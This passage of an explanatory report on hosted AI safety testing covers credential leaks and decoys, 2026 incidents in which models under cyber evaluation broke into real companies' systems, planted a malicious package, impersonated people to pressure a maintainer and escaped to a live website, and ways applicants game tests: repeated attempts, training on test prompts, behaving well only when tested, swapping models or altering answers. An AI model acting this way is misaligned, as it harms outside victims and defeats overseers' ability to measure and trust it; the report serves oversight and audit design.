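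Owners often fail to cancel exposed keys. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 petabytes of AI training data for secrets* found 349 working keys for GitHub, the code-sharing site, in the data, and 223 of them gave full permission to change code. On a testing platform, a similar key could let an outsider upload a different chatbot under the retailer's name or collect another applicant's results.

Even a key that expires after a day can give an attacker too much time. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, has handled cases in which attackers connected stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges. An operator should therefore issue a key that works only during the hour planned for the test, accept it only from the expected computers, and limit the number of requests it allows. An attacker who controls one of those computers could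 still use the key during that hour.

Decoys are cheap enough for a small operator to use. It can put false keys in its stored prompts and its model archive, where nobody has a legitimate reason to try them, and treat any use as a break-in. It can also send decoys through the applicant's API before the official test. The delays in Moore's study show that a week without any alerts would give little reassurance. Some addresses drew visitors after two or three days, one drew a visitor from China after 24 days, and others drew visitors only months later. Decoy web addresses can cause false alarms if the chatbot can browse the web, because it may open them while trying to answer.

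An operator needs a different kind of decoy to detect whether models have been trained on its prompts. It could write a few prompts around invented facts, such as a recall of a sofa that never existed, and send each one to a single applicant. If a later model mentions the sofa, the operator can tell which test leaked, but not which company on the prompt's route was responsible. The prompts may have leaked even if no model mentions the sofa, because models don't memorise everything they are trained on.

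## Incidents during hosted AI evaluations in 2026

In 2026, AI systems under test attacked other organisations from the testers' computers. Most of the known cases happened at Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that leading AI developers hire to measure how well their unreleased models can hack.

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester sets up a network for an invented company, hides a piece of information on one of its computers and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. To see what the model can do without them, the developer usually switches off the filters that stop ordinary customers from using it to hack, which leaves the test environment as the main protection for everybody outside it.

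### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular's August postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes two mistakes that weakened that protection. The test machines had internet access they shouldn't have had, and Irregular's engineers had given the invented company a name that matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks for such matches and says it missed this one because the domain was little known. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful a model found the real site and attacked it. The site lacked several common protections, so most advanced models could break into it easily.

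Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and a week into the review Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

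Each incident involved a different model:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the company whose name matched the invented one. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Mythos 5 put a malicious software package in a public library from which programmers download code. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
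- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic doesn't say who owned the other 14 systems that ran the package, so the count of three organisations may leave out some people the second incident affected.

Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, so they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. They responded differently to evidence that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't. Only the research model, the newest of the three, stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic says this may be a sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

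Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models, which it said had explained away inconvenient evidence and been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Other developers' models had run in the same environment. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its model had broken into a real website with the same name as the invented target, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. The same week, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* identifies the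 model as Muse Spark 1.1. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Meta learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full account.

Google was the last to confirm an incident. On 18 September it said that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini stopped in each case once it had identified the company as real.

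Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents show a problem with managing a supplier rather than what AI can do, because they came from one badly configured test environment and not from four developers losing control of four models. This correctly explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept going after it had worked out where it was.

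Accounts of the configuration mistake differ slightly. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these evaluations typically had internet access. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended, and that the fix was simple and took less than a day.

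Time pressure is a plausible part of the explanation. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models, which may have left too little time to check the test itself.

### Internet access by design at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given the models it was testing internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, a model acted outside the limits of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

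In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, a real person, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

AISI noticed much sooner than Irregular's customers did. The actions began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security team saw data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI cut off all users' access to the models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

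The test lacked detailed limits on where the models could connect, monitoring designed to watch it as it ran, and clear instructions. The prompt named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't cover what they could do on the open internet. AISI already used detailed network limits in all its other evaluations. It says that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

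A badly written prompt also made some runs harder by leading the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 misbehaved even in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic published its review of the case on 23 October, and the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) summarises the findings. Once the attack had begun, Mythos 5 was very hard to divert, even when Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers. Better instructions are worth having, but this finding suggests that operators shouldn't rely on them to contain a model.

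### Why the Hugging Face breach was a different failure

News reports often group these cases with the July breach of Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so there was no supplier with whom a misunderstanding could arise, and its test environment was closed as intended. The models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages, and then reached Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to a commentary in SC Media.

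At Irregular, checking the network settings before the test would have revealed the open connection. The same check would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, because nobody knew about the flaw. An operator can prepare for unknown flaws by adding more barriers behind the first and by monitoring for models that probe them. According to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), OpenAI fell short on monitoring because its staff had evidence of suspicious behaviour by the agents but missed the warning signs.

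METR (2026), an outside organization, also investigated the Hugging Face breach, using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July, and METR didn't examine OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs.

### A repeat in October

By October, every evaluation firm had reason to check its network settings, but Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, still sent AI agents to the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Trajectory Labs told the agents to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist and never to give up, to see whether an impossible task would make them break rules.

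TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that about 40 agents began probing the site on 20 October. Epoch AI noticed and gave them a decoy to query and a way to message its staff. Within three hours, the agents sent the decoy 36,411 requests and wrote 487 messages, some in the names of real Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs discovered this by rereading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations then moved the test to a local copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents recognised the copy and returned to the original.

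Epoch AI says in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that the agents got no private data. According to Trajectory Labs, they ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not verified this. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

AISI and Anthropic both concluded from the summer's cases that testers should confirm a task is solvable, since a model that can't reach its target looks for other routes. Trajectory Labs couldn't follow that advice because its experiment was designed around an impossible task. But it could have asked Epoch AI for permission beforehand and used an environment with no outside connection from the start.

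| Outside tester | Internet access | Main missing safeguards | What the models reached | Who noticed first, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Open by mistake | A check that the environment was sealed; live monitoring | Companies' systems, credentials and some production data | Anthropic, at least twelve weeks after the earliest incident |
| UK AISI | Open on purpose | Detailed network limits; live monitoring; clear instructions | Real accounts, services and people; no resulting harm found | AISI's security team, after three days |
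| Trajectory Labs | Open, then restricted | The site owner's consent; reliable isolation; live monitoring | Epoch AI's website, but no private data | Epoch AI, while the probing was under way |

### Who was responsible for what

As the operator, Irregular built the test environment, so it was responsible for the network settings and the choice of company name. It was also in the best position to notice the problem. It says the attacks were hard to spot because they usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and because records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity. Ordinary security software flags almost everything a model does in such a test.

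That is a fair point about the models' commands, but not about the addresses they connected to. If a test is supposed to have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a fault, however harmless the command that made it. The operator can detect such a connection without understanding what the model is trying to do.

The developer decides which safeguards to remove, and Anthropic also supplied the false statement that there was no internet access. Anthropic had transcripts of the tests but generally reviewed only a sample, automatically and after the fact. It acknowledged that a large security effort it began in April had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible way to fix things but doesn't settle who would have to compensate a victim.

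None of the published accounts blames a cloud provider. A provider normally supplies the machines and the tools for restricting their connections, and the customer decides which connections to allow. If the customer leaves one open, the provider's equipment is working as instructed. The provider would be more to blame if a restriction failed even though the customer had set it correctly.

A contract can state in advance who is responsible for the missing checks. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to block internet access by default, apart from the connection to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves the agreed limits. Testers should also tell the model in the prompt not to use the internet, rather than claim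 that there is none, because if that claim is false, the model has a reason to think that whatever it finds online is simulated.

In the Irregular cases, the victims mostly had to rely on the developers and the operator to tell them what had happened. Anthropic contacted the three organisations three days after identifying the incidents. Google says it contacted the organisations Gemini had entered and informed the authorities (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Irregular says it made sure that affected parties were notified. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to identify the companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When several developers' models attack the same site, each developer may assume that another has told the site's owner. It would be safer to make the operator responsible for telling victims and have the developer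 check that it has done so.

These reviews depended on stored transcripts, which hold the model's commands and often its written reasoning. Without the reasoning, Anthropic could have seen that Opus 4.7 attacked a company but not that it had recognised the company as real. AISI also had network records, which alerted it to the incident. It reviewed all 122 runs using automatic scanning and expert reading. If either organisation had deleted its records when the test ended, it could not have reconstructed what happened.

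### The missing total

On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company would not say whether other clients were affected. A spokesperson told him that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details". The spokesperson described the known incidents as instances of the same problem with one evaluation environment.

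The postmortem later that month also included no total. Irregular reported "a handful" of cases, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Without the number of simulations, readers cannot calculate the number of incidents from that rate, which could mean fewer than five in 50,000 runs or fewer than 100 in a million. Irregular again argued that the disclosures described one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents".

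Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He said an outside reader could check nothing in Irregular's postmortem, and pointed out that Irregular gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs. Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about the postmortem. The article seems mistaken in saying that Irregular didn't state whether affected third parties had been told, because the postmortem says they had.

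Other published facts support Woodward. Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents arose in three different scenarios. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google's confirmation came weeks later. At that point, Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all relevant developers in late July and had since fixed every known issue on its side.

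The four developers' accounts describe eight breached organisations: three each in Anthropic's and Google's, and one each in OpenAI's and Meta's. The number of different victims is probably smaller, because Irregular says different models attacked the same domain. It could be larger if a customer has not disclosed a breach.

The published figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single estimate of risk. Anthropic's figure is six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That total includes evaluations unrelated to Irregular, so the rate in the faulty environment must have been higher. AISI's figure is 10 runs out of 122, or about 8 per cent, in one difficult exercise with open internet access. Nobody has published a count of all hosted evaluations, so a general rate can't be estimated.

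The known cases are also a selective sample. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and companies that haven't searched theirs may have incidents they don't know about. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after news outlets had reported them. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that no regulator required Epoch AI or Trajectory Labs to publish their accounts. Epoch AI has proposed that testers obtain informed consent, monitor their tests actively and report fully afterwards.

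Some wider lists of incidents are less useful for judging hosted tests. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, lists a case in which the Kimi K3 model used a misconfigured environment to reach outside resources, but doesn't say who was running it.

The detailed reports show that a developer and an experienced tester can both believe for months that an environment is closed when it is open, but not how often this happens in tests like the furniture retailer's. A shopping chatbot is unlikely to hack anyone during a refusal test, so an open connection might cause no visible damage. The chatbot could still use it to send the hidden prompts to an outside server, and there would be no outside victim to report the leak.

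### Tracing a faulty configuration months later

According to the commentary in SC Media, a customer should be able to ask an operator, months after a test, whether its runs used a configuration that later proved unsafe. An ordinary contract may not be enough, because it usually requires the operator to notify a customer only if something goes wrong in that customer's own test. At Irregular, a fault discovered in Anthropic's runs also mattered to three other developers.

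Under the proposal, the operator would expand each run record to include the version of the test environment, the network rules actually in force, the list of targets and the safeguards that were switched on. It would notify every customer whose runs used a seriously faulty configuration, regardless of whose test revealed the fault. Customers could also require the operator to check their past runs against that configuration and report the result.

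Suppose the retailer's chatbot passed its refusal test on 9 March. In June, the operator discovers that version 14 of its test environment had an open internet connection from 1 to 20 March. If the run record lists version 14, the operator can tell the retailer the same day. The certification body can then ask for the network logs and, if they show outgoing traffic, repeat the test with fresh prompts. If the record lists version 13, the certificate stands. Without a record, the operator has to work out from old logs, if they still exist, which customers used version 14, or retest everyone who passed in March.

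Irregular contacted OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic, so it could evidently trace at least some affected runs quickly. But Irregular's customers are among the most powerful companies in the industry. The SC Media commentary argues that a contractual right would give smaller customers the direct answer that leading developers already get from their testers.

A weakness of the proposal is that the operator decides whether a fault is "serious" enough to report, and it has a commercial reason to say no. The contract could remove some of that discretion by listing faults that always count as serious, such as any unintended internet access, a scoring error that could change a pass into a fail, or safeguards that differ from those agreed. The customer also has to trust that nobody has altered the record, which is a separate technical problem.

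An operator can keep such records and still delete the applicant's material early, because a record of versions, dates and network rules contains no model weights, customer data or hidden prompts. It can delete the retailer's chatbot a month after the test and keep the record for as long as the certificate is valid. But an investigator also needs the transcript or the network logs to find out what a model did while the connection was open, and these can contain the material the applicant wanted deleted. The operator could keep them encrypted for a fixed period and open them only if it finds a fault in that run's configuration.

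## What a passed test shows when the applicant wants to pass

Suppose the operator has isolated its test environment, recorded every setting and kept its 1,000 prompts secret, and the furniture retailer's chatbot refuses all of them. A buyer still can't tell from this result alone how the chatbot treats shoppers. What the result shows depends partly on ordinary statistics and partly on what the retailer did to get it.

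### No failures in 1,000 prompts

Let p be the chatbot's true failure rate, the share of all such requests that it would fail to refuse. The chance that it refuses 1,000 independently chosen requests in a row is (1 − p)^1000. If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 37 per cent, so a perfect score would not be surprising. If p is 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and if p is 1 per cent, to about 1 in 23,000.

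After 1,000 clean replies, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent, because any higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. When every reply is clean, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so 100 prompts give 3 per cent and 10,000 give 0.03 per cent. The probability that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent also depends on how good such chatbots usually are, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent. A chatbot that only just meets the pass mark, with 990 refusals, has an upper bound of about 1.7 per cent.

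These figures hold only for requests drawn the same way as the test prompts. If the operator wrote 100 prompts and reworded each one ten times, the chatbot might treat all ten versions alike. The 1,000 replies would then carry little more information than 100, and the bound would be close to 3 per cent. The bound is also higher for any single kind of request. If 200 of the prompts ask for another customer's address, a clean result limits the failure rate on those requests to about 1.5 per cent. People who want to misuse a chatbot reword their requests until one works, rather than choosing them at random, and may then post the successful wording online.

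### Trying until a version passes

Repeated attempts help most when a chatbot falls just short of the pass mark. Suppose the retailer's chatbot has a true refusal rate of 90 per cent on harmful requests, and another scheme requires 920 refusals out of 1,000. The chatbot will refuse 900 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. The pass mark is about two standard deviations above the average, so a single attempt has about a 1.8 per cent chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in k attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.018)^k.

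| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 27 | 38% |

With 27 attempts, the retailer has an almost 40 per cent chance of getting a certificate that its chatbot doesn't deserve. It only has to keep quiet about the failed attempts, and doesn't have to improve the chatbot or break into anything.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the same chatbot tested on the same prompts will get roughly the same score each time. To benefit from luck, the retailer needs fresh prompts or versions that make different mistakes, but versions of one model tend to make similar ones. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated the effect of this similarity for developers who compare their best variant with a competitor's model. In their scenarios, 27 related variants needed the same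 statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. If that range applied to the refusal test, the retailer's chance of a pass would be roughly 9 to 29 per cent.

An outsider rarely knows how many attempts an applicant made. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden attempts would make luck a reasonable explanation for a published result, and the same reasoning applies to a test score. At the usual 5 per cent level, a score of 920 is good evidence against a true rate of 90 per cent only if the retailer made no more than two independent attempts. A score of 930 would still be good evidence after almost 90 attempts. A buyer who doesn't know the number of attempts should therefore ask for the score as well as the certificate.

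### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The figure of 27 comes from Meta's testing on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site scores the chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Developers could publish the score of the variant they preferred and leave out the rest.

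To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulation is weaker evidence, because the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

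LMArena, the site's operator, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that its rules had been public since March 2024 and allowed any developer to test variants, and that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error.

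That last point is correct, but it supports the criticism. A developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise, even if the models are identical. With 27 equally good variants, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates the gain from reporting the best of 27 at 32, 45 or 56 points, depending on how the votes are processed. Those figures come from a sample of 4,676 matches, and more votes per model would reduce them. The true gain is uncertain, but even a small one could change a ranking in which four other models placed between two copies of the same model.

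Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena has its reputation to protect. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. In its reply, it promised to mark scores as provisional only if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives every model tested anonymously before release a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the public version. Fresh votes are a sound remedy because the developer chose its variant before anyone cast them. But if Arena pools equal numbers of old and new votes, half of the original gain remains.

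Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. A later edition of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw models before release.

### When it pays to bluff

Private attempts make commercial sense if a certificate is worth enough. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) describes the basic game, typically played between a drug regulator and a company. The regulator announces a pass threshold and can't change it afterwards. The company then decides whether to pay for a trial. If it does, it earns a reward if the regulator approves its product and otherwise loses the cost of the trial.

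If a bad product passes by luck with probability q, the certificate is worth R and the test costs C, applying is profitable on average whenever qR is greater than C. For the chatbot with a true rate of 90 per cent, q is about 2 per cent, so the certificate has to be worth more than about 50 times the price of the test. A €500 test and a €40,000 contract would meet that condition. If the test is free, the retailer loses only its time by trying.

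The applicants' motives affect the value of every certificate. Suppose 10 good chatbots that nearly always pass apply alongside 100 weaker ones, whose true rate of 90 per cent is too low to deserve a certificate. If each makes one attempt, about 12 chatbots receive certificates, two of them undeserved. If the weaker chatbots each make 27 independent attempts, about 48 receive certificates, 38 of them undeserved. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that low-value applications can overrun a regulator in this way if it ignores the profit motive.

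The paper's remedy is a contract that limits the applicant's reward according to the strength of the evidence. If a chatbot narrowly passes, a certification body could give it a three-month certificate for one website and require a larger test for anything broader. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to adaptive experiments. In its setting, a regulator decides how widely a company may market a treatment.

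In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the applicant also chooses the size of its trial. A testing platform whose pass mark is a fixed percentage shouldn't allow this, because in a test of only 100 prompts, the chatbot with a true rate of 90 per cent would reach 92 per cent about a third of the time.

These models mainly cover whether companies run trials and how large they make them, not whether they falsify results. That is a reasonable simplification for drug companies, which face serious legal risks if they falsify data. It is less reasonable for an AI test run over an API, because the applicant's own server produces the replies.

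### Training on the test

A retailer that has seen the prompts can pass without luck. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked 31 models for signs of having trained on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. They gave each model the beginning of a problem and checked whether it could continue the text word for word. Then they repeated the test on versions that ChatGPT had reworded. A model that has never seen either version should do about equally well on both, so a much lower score on the reworded version suggests that the model remembers the original.

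Trask and colleagues cite this evidence of contamination in about half of the models. Most of it concerned the training portions of the two sets, which their makers publish for developers to use. Training on them isn't cheating, but it makes comparisons unfair if only some developers do it or disclose it. Less of the evidence concerned the test questions. Qwen-1.8B, a small model, correctly continued every sampled fragment of 25 problems from the MATH test set.

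The method can also miss contamination. Aquila2-34B had accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, but the word-for-word check didn't reveal it because the model had learned the answers in a different format. A certification body therefore can't treat a clean contamination check as proof that an applicant never saw the prompts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, contaminated models on purpose. They trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million weights, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at about 100 copies the scores jumped to the highest level the models reached. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the scores fell back to the near-zero level of uncontaminated models,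 because the contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics.

The models were tiny by current standards and could hardly solve any of the problems honestly, so the number of copies that matters may be quite different for a commercial chatbot. The stage of training also seems to matter. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested an existing model with about 7 billion weights after a final round of training on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and 61.2 per cent for a version trained on 1.2 million. Cheating thus raised the score less than a great deal of honest training did, but with far fewer examples.

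Schaeffer and colleagues found that making a model's replies more random disrupts memorised answers. It cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of lightly contaminated ones only by about half. The effect was greater for long solutions, because one wrong word can stop the model from reproducing the rest of a memorised text. A refusal may be only a sentence long, so extra randomness would probably reveal less in the retailer's case. Rewording the prompts is more promising, because if the chatbot refuses the original prompts but answers many of the reworded ones, the operator should suspect that it has memorised the originals.

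The same project found that a widely used scoring program accepted only about 70 per cent of the official solutions as correct. An operator can catch such faults by running its scorer on replies that people have already classified. If the scorer in the refusal test mistook a fifth of harmful answers for refusals, a run of 1,000 with no harmful answers detected would give an upper bound of almost 0.4 per cent instead of 0.3.

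Repeated attempts and contamination reinforce each other. If the operator sends fresh prompts over the retailer's API each time, the retailer can train on 27,000 prompts after 27 attempts. Singh and colleagues found a similar benefit on Chatbot Arena, where a developer with more variants also receives more of the users' questions. They trained a model on varying amounts of this data. With more of it, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the arena's style, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objected that a fixed set scored by an AI judge doesn't represent its live human votes. The objection is fair, but a hosted safety test with fixed prompts and automatic scoring resembles ArenaHard more closely than it resembles the live site.

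### Behaving well only during the test

A chatbot can also pass because it treats test prompts differently from real ones. Suppose it behaves safely whenever an input looks like a test, and otherwise fails 5 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 99 per cent of the operator's prompts look like a test, but only 1 per cent of real requests do. The failure rates are then:

- in the test, 1% × 5% = 0.05 per cent
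- in real use, 99% × 5% = 4.95 per cent

The chatbot fails 0.05 per cent of the time with the tester and 4.95 per cent of the time with real users, which is 99 times as often. It still has about a 61 per cent chance of refusing all 1,000 test prompts (0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.61), and it is practically certain to reach the pass mark of 990. A buyer who relied on the upper bound of 0.3 per cent would underestimate the real failure rate by a factor of more than 16.

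A retailer can build such a chatbot by accident. If it adjusts its filters until they catch the practice prompts, the filters may detect the style of those prompts rather than the harm in them. Advanced language models can also often recognise a test from its wording or setting, and may behave differently when they do.

The operator could improve the test by making its prompts more realistic, but not by adding more of the same kind. Even 100,000 such prompts would only measure more precisely how often the chatbot fails when a prompt looks like a test. If only half of the prompts looked like a test, the chatbot would fail about 25 out of 1,000 and almost certainly miss the pass mark. Real shoppers make spelling mistakes, mention their orders and ask for something improper halfway through a complaint about a delivery. The operator could model its prompts on real conversations, with the customers'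 permission and personal details removed, or ask people to play shoppers.

### Changing the model or its answers

After certification, the retailer may use a different chatbot. Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, when a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version they had voted for. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested model to appeal to human voters. Meta had labelled that model "experimental", so the swap wasn't entirely hidden, but most readers missed what the label meant.

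Arena now requires developers who want a score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. The written confirmation gives it clear grounds to do so, but enforcement still depends on Arena detecting the difference.

A repeat test needs new prompts, because a company can change its model and still give the same answers to the old ones. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) analysed a company that answers an auditor's questions with one model and then switches to another that gives identical answers to those questions. They proved that if the company's models are flexible enough to produce any combination of answers, no method of choosing the questions does better than picking them at random. The answers already collected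 don't limit how the new model treats anything else. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, but a retailer could do the same by storing the 1,000 test prompts and sending only those to a more cautious chatbot.

During an API test, the retailer could also keep its chatbot and alter a few replies. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few altered answers may be enough to pass a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor compares approval rates for two groups of 200 people, and the difference is one percentage point above the limit. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the company can bring the difference down to the limit by changing two of its 400 answers.

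*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who sees only replies from the applicant's test connection can't detect any manipulation that satisfies the pass mark, however many questions the auditor asks. The auditor needs something to compare the replies with. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) suggests using prior knowledge of which sets of answers are likely. The operator could also pose as a customer and ask the public chatbot some of the same questions.

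Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the chance that such checks succeed. The applicant alters m of n answers, and the auditor already knows the true answer to k of its questions. If q is the probability that the applicant can't tell a check question from the others, the chance of detecting at least one altered answer is 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k. Suppose the retailer's chatbot would fail 30 of 1,000 prompts, so the retailer alters 20 replies to reach 990 passes. If the operator includes 50 checks and the retailer can't recognise any of them, the chance of detection is about 64 per cent. If the retailer recognises half of them, the chance is about 40 per cent. A chatbot can also give different replies to the same prompt, so a single mismatch would justify further checks but wouldn't prove fraud.

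Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real test inside a larger one. The company answers, say, 10,000 questions. The auditor collects 1,000 of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching items from a database without revealing which ones. The company doesn't know which answers count, so it has to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing, which makes detection more likely. The method requires no changes to the model. In a hosted refusal test, however, the retailer sees all 10,000 prompts and can train on them afterwards.

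### How well the remedies work

**A limit on attempts** is easy to explain and enforce. With three independent attempts, the chatbot with a true rate of 90 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing, compared with almost 40 per cent with 27 attempts. NIST already limits attempts in its face recognition tests. A company could get around a limit by applying through a subsidiary or going to another operator, so the limit should apply to the product and everyone who has a stake in it.

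The operator could instead allow more attempts and raise the pass mark. If it required 930 refusals instead of 920, the chance of at least one pass in 27 attempts would fall below 2 per cent. But more honest applicants would also fail. A chatbot with a true refusal rate of 93 per cent passes about 90 per cent of the time at the lower mark and about half the time at the higher one.

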